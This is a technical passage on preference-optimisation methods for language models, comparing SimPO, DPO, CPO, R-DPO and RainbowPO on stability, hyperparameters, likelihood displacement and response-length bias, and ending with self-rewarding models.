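An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. Suppose there are N possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/N. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log(1/N), which equals log N − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy. Since log N is constant, lowering the divergence is the same as raising the entropy. In this sense SimPO's core has a reference model that gives a random string of tokens the same probability as a sentence of the same length.

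Çağatan and Akgün derive the preference term of CPO. Their derivation does not yield the division by length or γ, which they describe as practical additions. Both matter a great deal in practice. When Meng and colleagues trained the Mistral 7B base model without the division by length, its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Setting γ to zero instead lowered it to 16.8%.

SimPO's division by length almost follows from a small change to the training objective. If we divide each answer's contribution to the entropy bonus by its number of tokens and repeat the optimisation, we get the difference between SimPO's two scores plus a correction of α/|y⁺| − α/|y⁻|. For the worked pair with α = 2, this correction is only −0.02. The target margin still has no such derivation.

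### What happened when the entropy bonus replaced the KL penalty online

If SimPO corresponds to an entropy bonus, the bonus might also replace the KL penalty in online reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They trained three Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each sampled summary, the policy earned one of two amounts:

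with the KL penalty: reward − β · ( log π(y | x) − log ref(y | x) )

with the entropy bonus: reward − (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

They tried six values of β, the coefficient of the entropy bonus, from 0.01 to 0.5. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 1e-6 or lower. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with the human summaries.

| Model | KL penalty, rate 1e-6 | Entropy bonus, rate 1e-6 | Entropy bonus, lower rates |
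|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable | Failed | Stable at 1e-7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable | Failed | Failed at 1e-7 and 5e-8, with every coefficient |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable | Failed | Stable at 1e-7 |

The failures were cases of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score goes up while the real quality of the answers goes down. None of the 2.8B runs with the entropy bonus beat the SFT model they started from. Even in the stable 1B runs, the bonus made little difference, since a coefficient of zero worked about as well. Entropy rose in the runs that failed and fell in those that stayed stable, so the bonus may have rewarded the failure.

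Çağatan and Akgün attribute the contrast to the entropy bonus's lack of a restoring force. For example, suppose an ordinary 50-token summary has a log-probability of −40 under both the policy and the reference model, while a garbled one of the same length has −200 under the policy and −400 under the reference model. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts nothing from the ordinary summary's score and 10 points from the garbled one's. The entropy bonus adds 0.04 points to the ordinary summary's score and 0.2 to the garbled one's. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts towards text that the reference model finds improbable, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so it can't pull the policy back towards its starting point.

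Two further experiments partly support this account. Limiting the size of each update far more tightly than usual did not stabilise the 2.8B model, which suggests that the instability came from the training objective rather than the optimiser. Replacing the entropy bonus with an entropy penalty, with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, stabilised the 1B model at a learning rate of 1e-6 but did not stabilise the 2.8B model at either of its learning rates.

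These results come from one task and one model family, with one random seed per setting. The 2.8B model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one, and Çağatan and Akgün say they cannot rule out chance. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus also differed in strength. The penalty is a sum over all tokens and the bonus is an average, so at equal β a change in a 50-token summary's log-probability counts 50 times as much in the penalty. By this measure, even the largest entropy coefficient was weaker than the KL coefficient of 0.05. This difference, rather than the missing reference model, may explain some of the contrast.

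SimPO avoids the worst of the problem because it normally trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy gets no reward for strange new answers outside the dataset. But fixed data alone does not keep training stable. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on fixed TL;DR pairs, a learning rate of 1e-6, which is known to suit DPO, led to overoptimisation at every γ from 0 to 2. SimPO worked well at 2e-7.

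### Choosing β, γ and the learning rate

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's policy stayed reasonably close to the starting model, measured by KL divergence on held-out chosen answers. They attribute this to a small learning rate, preference data that covers many kinds of task, and the ability of language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. A higher β reduced the divergence, though less sharply than in DPO. They add that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

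The table below lists the published settings. All runs used one pass over the data and batches of 128 pairs. The last column converts γ into a target ratio, e^(γ/β), between the chosen and rejected answers' per-token probabilities. At this ratio, the chosen answer leads by exactly γ. Changing β alone therefore changes the target.

| Starting model | β | γ | Learning rate | Target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
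| Mistral 7B base, after SFT | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3e-7 | 2.23 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5e-7 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 8B base, after SFT | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6e-7 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1e-6 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, labels from a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 1e-6 | 1.35 |

Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. These are sensible starting values, but only two of the five rows lie fully inside both ranges, so a developer with a new model or new data will probably need to tune both.

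#### The learning rate

The learning rate has the clearest documented effect on what a model forgets. After users complained that the released Llama 3 model had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower learning rates. They later did the same with Gemma 2 9B.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
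| Llama 3 8B Instruct, before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO at 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO at 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO at 1e-6 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, before SimPO | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| SimPO at 6e-7 | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO at 8e-7 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| SimPO at 1e-6 | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

For Llama 3, doubling the learning rate from 5e-7 to 1e-6 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.1 points but lowered the GSM8K score by 19.6 points. The lower rate had produced two-thirds of the total gain on AlpacaEval 2 with almost no forgetting. The sweep has no value between the two, so it does not show whether the GSM8K score falls gradually or suddenly. Gemma 2 lost almost nothing at any learning rate tested. Meng and colleagues suspect some underlying difference between the two models but do not identify it.

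A reference model would not necessarily have prevented the loss. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which initially scored 78.1% on GSM8K. Its score fell to 56.6% with SimPO and to 51.2% with DPO, which uses a reference model. The simplest protection is to start with a learning rate of about 5e-7 and raise it only if scores on mathematics and knowledge tests don't fall.

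#### The target margin

In experiments by Meng and colleagues, raising γ from zero first improved the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and then reduced it. The chosen answers became less probable as γ rose, and the output eventually degenerated.

This may be because a larger γ forces the rejected answer's probability much lower. With β = 2, a lead of γ = 1 requires the chosen answer's per-token probability to be 1.65 times the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer stays at 0.45, the rejected one has to fall to 0.27. With γ = 4, the ratio is 7.4 and the rejected answer has to fall to 0.06. Making ordinary, readable text that unlikely also suppresses wording the model needs in good answers. ORPO's mild penalty is meant to reduce this risk.

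A high learning rate makes this worse. In the Pythia 1B runs at 1e-6, a larger γ led to even steeper falls in probability, while at 2e-7 a suitable γ helped. Settling the learning rate before tuning γ is therefore safer.

Jang and colleagues found SimPO highly sensitive to γ between 0.3 and 1.4 and tried to learn the margin instead. Their method, implicit policy regularised preference optimisation (IRPO), is different from the iterative reasoning method also called IRPO. It trains a second model to tell chosen from rejected answers and uses that model's output to set a margin for each pair, so γ no longer needs tuning. But the length-normalised version had a lower length-controlled win rate than a well-tuned SimPO in three of four settings. Training the second model also takes more time per run than dropping the reference model saves. One run took 3.7 hours, compared with 2.0 for DPO and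 1.5 for SimPO.

### When both answers become less probable

The DPO and SimPO losses depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so they can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a prompt that has three possible answers, only two of which are in the training data. The starting probabilities below come from that paper, and the two outcomes are added here for comparison.

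| | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Outcome without displacement | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Outcome with displacement | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

In both outcomes B is twice as probable as A, so the DPO loss is the same. If each answer is one token long, the SimPO loss is the same too. But in the second outcome B has become less probable than before training, and the model now usually gives answer C, which the data contains no information about. If C is harmful or nonsensical, training has made the model worse even though the loss improved.

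Earlier work, as Im and colleagues summarise it, linked displacement to pairs whose two answers are very similar, either in their wording or in the model's internal representations. That makes intuitive sense, since an update that lowers one of two near-identical texts will tend to lower the other. Im and colleagues propose a more general cause, which is that neither loss contains anything to keep the total probability of the two answers steady. They add a penalty that does this:

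penalty = λ · ( log( (p(y⁺) + p(y⁻)) / (p_ref(y⁺) + p_ref(y⁻)) ) )²

p is the per-token probability, and p_ref is its value under the reference model. In the example, the first outcome has no penalty because A and B still add up to 0.70. In the second they add up to 0.30, and the penalty is 0.72 · λ. An SFT term always pushes the chosen answer's probability up, whereas this penalty discourages changes to the total in either direction. For long answers, the sum is only a rough substitute for the real total probability, because per-token probabilities are not probabilities of whole answers and two of them can add up to more than one.

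Im and colleagues call the resulting methods N-DPO and N-SimPO. They trained three models on UltraFeedback. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.7 / −2.8 | 25.5 / −1.0 | 26.3 / −3.3 | 26.1 / −3.4 |
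| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 / −3.3 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 26.7 / +1.1 | 25.5 / +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 9.0 / −1.6 | 9.9 / +0.7 | 5.2 / −0.7 | 8.7 / −4.8 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. Part of this gain comes from length normalisation, which N-DPO also adds. In a separate comparison with length normalisation in both versions, the penalty raised the win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-DPO's own scores differ by more than that between the two sets of results (25.0% and 29.4% for Llama 3.1), so it is uncertain how much the penalty contributes.

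Adding the penalty to SimPO made almost no difference for Mistral. With Llama 3.1, it slightly lowered chat quality but improved test scores. With OLMo, it did the reverse, and the changes were larger. The penalty also brings back the reference model, whose probabilities the developer has to compute for every pair, so there is little reason to add it to SimPO by default.

The paper's token-level analysis is more useful for judging a training run. In Llama 3.1 trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in an answer was typically about 10. A few tokens therefore account for much of the displacement, which helps explain how a model can write better answers while the recorded probability of good answers falls. A moderate fall in the chosen answers' log-probability is normal and isn't a reason to stop training.

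### Mixing a reference model with a fixed margin

RainbowPO lies between SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Its margin for each pair is a weighted average of the reference model's margin and a fixed γ:

margin for the pair = α · (β · reference model's lead per token) + (1 − α) · γ

The weight α is unrelated to the α of the entropy bonus. The loss equals SimPO's at α = 0 and length-normalised DPO's at α = 1. In the worked pair, the reference model's average log-probability is 0.10 lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. With β = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.25, the margin is 0.25 · (−0.2) + 0.75 · 1 = 0.70, compared with 1 in SimPO and −0.2 in length-normalised DPO.

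Zhao and colleagues justify the mixture by treating γ as a reference model too. They imagine an ideal policy that favours the chosen answer by the same ratio in every pair. Such a policy can exist if each prompt has only one pair, but not if a prompt has three ranked answers. If the first beats the second by a ratio of 1.65 and the second beats the third by the same ratio, the first must beat the third by 2.72 rather than 1.65. The mixture may still be useful as a practical compromise.

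In the RainbowPO experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, mixing raised the length-controlled win rate of length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%, but lowered that of DPO without length normalisation from 41.9% to 40.2%. The full RainbowPO method, which also weights pairs by the model's uncertainty, reached 51.7% after three passes over the data. Removing the mixture from the full method lowered its score by 1.1 points with GPT-4 as the judge, but raised it by 0.7 points with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

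The more interesting result for stability is that RainbowPO gained more than SimPO from longer training. Going from one pass over the data to three raised RainbowPO from 48.1% to 51.7%, but SimPO only from 48.0% to 48.4%. A mixed margin may therefore be worth trying when preference data is scarce and a developer wants to use it several times. However, the evidence covers one model and one benchmark, and the method adds a setting to tune and needs a pass through the reference model. Zhao and colleagues kept the search small by tuning γ at α = 0 before varying α.

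### What to monitor during a run

The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop a run, because it can keep falling while the model degenerates. As the last section explained, accuracy on held-out preference pairs has the same weakness. A developer needs measurements that do not depend on the gap between two answers.

| Measurement | Healthy run | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of existing skills, such as GSM8K | Stays within sampling error of the starting score | Falls by more than about 3 points |
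| Average log-probability of held-out chosen answers | Level, or falls slowly | Falls steeply, together with that of the rejected answers |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Rises early, then slowly | Keeps climbing without levelling off, while answers stop improving |
| KL divergence between successive checkpoints | Stays bounded | Grows from one checkpoint to the next |
| Entropy of newly sampled answers | Level or falling | Rises while the training score also rises |
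| A few dozen sampled answers, read by a person | Clear and varied | Repetition, broken formatting or garbled text |

Only the first row has a numerical limit, which is based on sampling error. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A fall of more than 3 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though a smaller test set would need a wider limit. By this rule, the Llama 3 run at 5e-7, which lost 1.5 points, would have passed, and the run at 1e-6, which lost 21, would have clearly failed.

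The trends in KL divergence and entropy come mostly from the online Pythia experiments, so they are weaker evidence about SimPO on fixed pairs. Çağatan and Akgün found severe overoptimisation in the 2.8B model at a KL divergence that did no visible harm to the 1B model. Because no single KL value can serve as a limit for all models, it is more useful to compare a run with earlier runs of the same model.

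Measuring KL divergence requires the starting model, but the developer can do it after training by saving checkpoints during the run, sampling a few hundred answers from each, and scoring them with both that checkpoint and the starting model. This takes far less compute than a reference pass over the whole dataset.

When a run fails one of these checks, the developer should go back to the last good checkpoint and first try halving the learning rate. If that does not help, the next step is to lower γ. If the model still collapses, the cause may be wrong labels, which neither setting can fix.

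## Measuring and controlling response length

A training run can stay stable and still teach a model to write longer answers that are no better. Papers use the term "length bias" for this result and for two of its possible causes. One is a length gap in the data, where the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones. The other is a bias in the loss, where the number of tokens in an answer affects its score or its share of the update. Either cause can occur without the other, and neither always makes the trained model write more, so a developer has to measure the data gap, the loss bias and the trained model's answer length separately.

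A length gap can be justified, because a fuller answer is often better. But a length bias in the loss comes from summing log-probabilities and is unrelated to what people prefer.

### How summed log-probabilities distort training

CPO's preference term scores each answer by the sum of its token log-probabilities, without a reference model. With this score and β = 0.1, the worked pair has a margin of −4.5 and a loss of 4.51, mostly because the chosen answer is twice as long.

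If the labels are swapped so that the short answer is the chosen one, the margin becomes +4.5 and the loss falls to 0.01. The strength of the update under this loss is 0.099 for the original pair and 0.001 for the swapped one, so the update is about 90 times as strong when the longer answer is the chosen one. With the original labels, the policy would have to raise the chosen answer's per-token probability from 0.45 to 0.70 to bring the margin up to zero without changing the rejected answer's probability.

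Meng and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real dataset. They trained one model with SimPO and another with SimPO minus its length normalisation, then compared the average log-probabilities of the two answers in each training pair. The model trained with normalisation gave chosen answers a higher average log-probability than rejected ones whatever the difference in length, while the other model gave them a lower one when they were the shorter answers.

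DPO avoids the initial offset, because every margin starts at zero. But length affects the margin again as training goes on. Let n⁺ and n⁻ be the token counts of the two answers, and g⁺ and g⁻ their average gains per token over the reference model. The DPO margin then splits into two parts:

margin = β · (n⁺ + n⁻)/2 · (g⁺ − g⁻) + β · (n⁺ − n⁻) · (g⁺ + g⁻)/2

The first part depends on which answer has gained more per token, and the second on which answer is longer. In the worked pair, both answers have gained 0.10 per token, so the first part is zero and the second, 0.1 × 50 × 0.10 = 0.5, is the whole margin. When the chosen answer is longer, DPO can therefore lower its loss by making both answers more probable, even if neither gains more per token than the other.

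### What happened when SimPO lost its length normalisation

Meng and colleagues tested the effect of normalisation on two models. The table gives average output lengths and win rates in per cent. The two benchmarks count length in different units, so lengths are comparable only within a row.

| | Mistral 7B base, with | Mistral 7B base, without | Mistral 7B Instruct, with | Mistral 7B Instruct, without |
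|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.5 | 11.9 | 32.1 | 19.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 20.8 | 13.2 | 34.8 | 19.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 16.6 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| Output length, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,868 | 2,345 | 2,193 | 2,067 |
| Output length, Arena-Hard | 699 | 851 | 539 | 679 |

Without length normalisation, every win rate fell, and both models did worse than with plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled measure. Answers grew by 22% to 26% in three of the four length comparisons. In the fourth, Mistral 7B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, answers became 6% shorter, but the length-controlled win rate still fell by 13 points. Normalisation therefore does more than limit length. It also lets the model learn from pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

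The SimPO paper also reports the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. A correlation of 1 would mean that longer answers were always more probable per token. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The SFT model's correlation was close to SimPO's, so some correlation is normal.

These figures describe how a model scores existing text and do not predict how much it will write. DPO had a clearly higher correlation than SimPO, but its answers were shorter in the same setting.

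A later test found that removing normalisation lowered win rates much less. Liao and colleagues report length-controlled win rates without normalisation of 30.5% for Mistral 7B Instruct and 42.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their main results with normalisation are 32.1% and 44.7%, so the losses appear to be 1.6 and 2.3 points.

The Mistral comparison is doubtful. Plain DPO has no length normalisation to remove, yet it scores 20.3% on Mistral in this test and 26.8% in the main results. The main results for DPO and SimPO also match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, so the two sets of Mistral numbers probably come from different runs. For Llama, the two DPO scores are almost identical (40.2% and 40.3%), so the 2.3-point loss is more credible. Meng and colleagues did not run this test on Llama.

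The two papers still conflict on Mistral 7B Instruct, which scored 19.1% without normalisation in Meng and colleagues' paper and 30.5% in Liao and colleagues'. The training data is unlikely to explain the difference. Liao and colleagues say they used UltraFeedback's existing pairs, while Meng and colleagues had the model write its own. According to Meng and colleagues, the existing pairs have the larger length gap, so removing normalisation should have done more harm with them.

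A different β is a more plausible explanation. With summed scores, the worked pair has a margin of −90 at β = 2 but only −0.45 at β = 0.01, where the distortion would be mild. This explanation remains a guess because both papers list the β values they tried only for the normalised loss. The smaller figure is not a good enough reason to drop normalisation from SimPO.

### Does SimPO write longer answers than DPO?

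Meng and colleagues describe SimPO as exploiting length only minimally, but their measurements are more mixed. The next table shows average output lengths on AlpacaEval 2, with SimPO's change relative to DPO on both benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | Change, AlpacaEval 2 | Change, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base, after SFT | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 | +26% | +11% |
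| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 | +21% | +4% |
| Llama 3 8B base, after SFT | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 | +13% | +25% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 | −3% | −5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, labels from a stronger reward model | 1,920 | 2,000 | 1,777 | −11% | −13% |

Models trained with SimPO produced longer responses than those trained with DPO in three settings and shorter ones in two. Training the Mistral base model with SimPO doubled the length of its answers. According to the SimPO paper, responses on Arena-Hard were only around 5% longer than with DPO, which matches the results for Mistral 7B Instruct but not for the two base models. The phrase "minimal exploitation" is too generous for every setting except Llama 3 8B Instruct.

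Newer results are closer to the claim. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) trained Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. SimPO's answers were 1% to 7% shorter than DPO's. The study used one random seed and did not fully retune every baseline, but SimPO's answers were shorter for both models and both sets of test prompts. Whether SimPO lengthens answers seems to depend more on the starting model and the data than on the loss.

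### What a length-controlled win rate leaves out

The difference between SimPO's length-controlled and raw win rates cannot show whether training made the model wordier. Whether the length-controlled rate is higher or lower mostly depends on whether the model writes less or more than GPT-4 Turbo, the model it competes against. In the SimPO paper's four main settings, every model with an average length below 1,950 scored higher after the length correction, including models that had received no preference training, and every model above 2,050 scored lower. Meng and colleagues cite the difference as further evidence of restraint, saying that SimPO's length-controlled rate is consistently higher, but for Mistral 7B Instruct it is lower, at 32.1% against a raw rate of 34.8%.

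The correction alone can also put one method ahead of another. When a stronger reward model supplied the labels for Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. After the correction, SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2%. A lead is reasonable because SimPO matched DPO's raw win rate with answers that were 11% shorter, but its size depends on how well the regression estimates the judge's preference for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues found that one model's corrected score still varied by almost ten points when they asked it for shorter or longer answers. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, but a five-point lead between models with different output lengths is still less certain than its sampling error suggests.

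The regression adjusts only for length. If a judge favours headings and bullet points, a model that learns to use them still gets a higher score. The adjusted score also doesn't show how long the answers are, which matters to users who read them and to whoever pays for the tokens.

The version of Arena-Hard that Meng and colleagues used does not correct for length. This matters for comparing CPO with SimPO. On Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, 22.6% to 21.0%, but lost on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 23.8% to 32.1%. CPO scores answers by their summed log-probability, and it wrote the longest AlpacaEval 2 answers of any method in three of the four main settings. On Mistral 7B Instruct, its answers were 48% longer than SimPO's.

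The Mistral model that Liao and colleagues trained without normalisation probably wrote long answers, since its win rate fell from 38.2% to 30.5% after correction for length.

### R-DPO: a penalty on length

Developers who want to keep the reference model have two main ways to control length. R-DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds the difference in token counts to the DPO margin:

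loss = −log σ( DPO margin + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

α sets the strength of the penalty. The plus sign can look wrong at first, because a longer chosen answer makes the loss smaller. But a small loss also means a small update. The model learns less from pairs that the longer answer won, and more from pairs that it lost.

With α = 0.05, the lowest value that Meng and colleagues tried, the 50-token difference in the worked pair adds 2.5 to the margin, raising it from 0.5 to 3.0. The strength of the update falls from 0.038 to 0.005. With the labels swapped, the margin falls from −0.5 to −3.0 and the strength rises from 0.062 to 0.095. The penalty grows with every token, so a difference of 200 tokens would add 10 to the margin and leave the pair with almost no effect on training. Datasets with long answers therefore need a much smaller α.

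Meng and colleagues found that R-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were shorter than DPO's in every setting, by 10% for the Mistral base model and by 1% to 4% elsewhere. The length-controlled win rate for the Mistral base model was 17.4% with R-DPO and 15.1% with DPO, and in the other settings the two methods differed by less than a point. Since each win rate has a standard deviation of about one point, R-DPO is best seen as a fairly safe way to shorten answers slightly.

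### Length-normalised DPO, and why the data decides

Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's gain over the reference model by its number of tokens:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) · log( π(y⁺ | x) / ref(y⁺ | x) ) − (β / |y⁻|) · log( π(y⁻ | x) / ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

The margin is now β · (g⁺ − g⁻), and the part that depended on which answer was longer is gone. For the worked pair, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693, the same as before training.

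As an earlier section described, this change raised the Mistral base model's length-controlled win rate by 5.9 points and lowered Mistral 7B Instruct's by 5.1. Meng and colleagues say this is because only the base model's pairs had a large length gap.

Such a gap matters because, when chosen answers are usually longer, the length part of the DPO margin pushes in the same direction in most pairs and its effects add up. These effects largely cancel if the longer answer is chosen about half the time, which leaves little for normalisation to remove.

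This does not explain why normalisation lowered Mistral 7B Instruct's score by five points. One possible reason is that it also changes how much weight pairs get relative to each other. Under plain DPO, a pair of 500-token answers builds up margin ten times as fast as a pair of 50-token answers with the same lead per token. β may also have been too low. Averages are far smaller than sums, so a β that suits DPO is much too low for the normalised version, and Meng and colleagues do not give the value they used in this test. The two runs also differed in the starting model and the source of the answers. Normalisation does not always hurt instruction-tuned models, as it raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score by 2.4 points in the RainbowPO experiments.

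Khorasani and colleagues provide a closer comparison, training their own variant of DPO with and without length normalisation. The variant uses a larger margin for stronger preferences and a learned scale for each prompt. Normalisation made its answers 4% to 8% shorter and raised its win rate against DPO, for example from 55.8% to 65.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model on 800 prompts. A reward model judged these comparisons without correcting for length, but a bias towards long answers cannot explain the gain, because the normalised version's answers were shorter.

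### Length-normalised DPO on long reasoning

Some researchers, including Wu and Echarghaoui, now treat the normalised loss as the standard form of DPO. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used it to train Limite 1B, an open mathematics model with one billion parameters, released in late 2026. Their paper, *Limite 1B*, describes a short DPO stage of 140 updates between distillation and reinforcement learning. They averaged the gains per token so that the training signal would favour neither shorter nor longer answers, and set β to 5.

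Length normalisation matters more for answers like these, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose the preferred solution has 10,000 tokens, the rejected one has 5,000, and both have gained 0.01 in log-probability per token relative to the reference model. Plain DPO with β = 0.1 would give the pair a margin of 5 and almost stop training on it, even though the policy had learned nothing about which solution was better.

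Judging by its test scores, the model nevertheless seems to have begun writing much longer solutions. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens per answer, DPO improved the results on all seven mathematics benchmarks, by 4 to 9 points. With a limit of about 64,000, it improved the results on three and worsened them on four. Before the DPO stage, doubling the limit raised scores by at most 2.5 points on any benchmark. Afterwards it raised them by 6 to 14, presumably because many solutions no longer fitted into the shorter limit. This evidence is indirect, and the evaluations at the two limits also differed in a technical setting. But it is consistent with the policy learning to write longer solutions from the data rather than from a bias in the loss. As with Olmo 3, the chosen solutions came from a much larger model than the rejected ones. If the larger model reasons at greater length, even a loss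 with no length bias will teach the policy to do the same.

### A procedure for controlling length

Counting the tokens in every chosen and rejected answer before training, using the policy's tokeniser, shows how the two differ in length. The average difference and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer are enough to start with. That share is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer. With 10,000 pairs, its standard error is half a percentage point, so a value between 49% and 51% means that there is no clear gap. Separate counts for each source of prompts are useful because opposite gaps can cancel out in the total.

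The result narrows down the choice of loss.

| Situation | First choice |
|---|---|
| Loss without a reference model | Keep length normalisation, whatever the gap |
| DPO, chosen answers clearly longer | Length-normalised DPO with a newly tuned β |
| DPO, no clear gap | Plain DPO, with the normalised version as a second run |
| DPO, answers still too long after training | R-DPO with a small α, or fewer pairs in which the longer answer won |

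One reference point for the new β is the old value multiplied by the average answer length, which leaves the margin unchanged for an answer of that length. With an old β of 0.1 and an average of 300 tokens, this gives 30. Published values are lower, such as 5 in Limite 1B, so the search should extend well below 30.

Sampling answers to the same few hundred prompts from the starting model, a DPO baseline and the new model shows how training changed response length. All three models should use the same temperature and a token limit that few answers reach. The measures to compare are the average and median lengths and the share of answers cut off at the limit. A sudden jump in length can be a sign of collapse. In tests by Khorasani and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with β-DPO, which adjusts β during training, wrote answers more than twice as long as the DPO model's and won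 only 9% of comparisons against that model.

If the new model writes longer answers and also wins more often, it helps to compare its raw and length-controlled win rates. A rise in the raw rate alone suggests that the judge favours longer answers. If both rise, a further check is to count only the prompts on which the new model and the baseline wrote answers of similar length, say within 10% of each other. If the lead disappears on those prompts, it probably came from the longer answers.

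## Building preference pairs from the model's own answers

The preference pairs limit what the policy can learn, whichever loss the developer chooses. People are slow to write and compare answers, and pairs written by other models may contain text that the policy would never produce. Many developers therefore have the policy write both answers in each pair. That alone does not remove the need for outside labels, because the developer still needs a way to decide which answer is better.

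### Sampling, scoring and pairing

Most methods follow the same procedure:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
2. Give each answer a score.
3. Keep the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected, and drop the prompt if their scores are equal.
4. Train on the pairs, usually with DPO.
5. Repeat with the new model as the policy and, for DPO, also as the new reference model.

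The SimPO experiments with five sampled answers per prompt, described in the first section, ran the first four steps once, at a temperature of 0.8 and with a separate reward model as the scorer. Developers still use outside scorers. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers scored its writing samples with a reward model they had trained themselves. For *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, a frontier model criticised the policy's answers and provided the preferred response. All three methods rely on labels from outside the policy, which can be removed only if the policy also does the scoring.

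Sampling more answers widens the score gap between the best and worst, which form the preference pair. If scores follow a normal distribution, this gap averages 2.1 standard deviations for four answers, 2.7 for seven and 3.5 for sixteen. But picking the extremes also favours answers that the scorer has misjudged. If the scorer's random error varies as much as the real quality of the answers, half of the gap is error. Averaging several scores for each answer reduces this error, but not mistakes that the scorer repeats every time.

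More samples also help some comparisons more than others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows mathematically that the learned margin between two answers grows faster with the number of samples when the model often produces answers that rank between them. Few answers may rank between a correct solution and a near miss, so extra sampling may do little to separate those two.

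### The model as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the policy write grades for its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples checked against human rankings. In each later round, a fixed chat model wrote new prompts and the policy wrote four answers to each. The policy then graded each answer three times, and the average was the answer's score.

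The grading prompt describes an additive five-point scale. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering much of the question, a third for usefully answering its basic elements, a fourth for being clear and well organised, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification and then the total.

The SFT model's agreement with human rankings depends heavily on the wording of this prompt. Agreement was 65.1% with this prompt but 26.6% with another five-point prompt, which described the levels as multiple-choice options. Guessing would give 50%, so the low figure probably includes many ties counted as errors.

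| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9 | 1,092 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| After one round | 15.4 | 1,552 | 80.4 | 59.3 |
| After two rounds | 20.4 | 2,552 | 81.7 | 57.7 |

The win rate doubled, but answers also became more than twice as long, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts. The model became a slightly better judge too, although the new training data contained almost no grading. But the human-checked grading examples had helped it more, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before self-rewarding added another three points.

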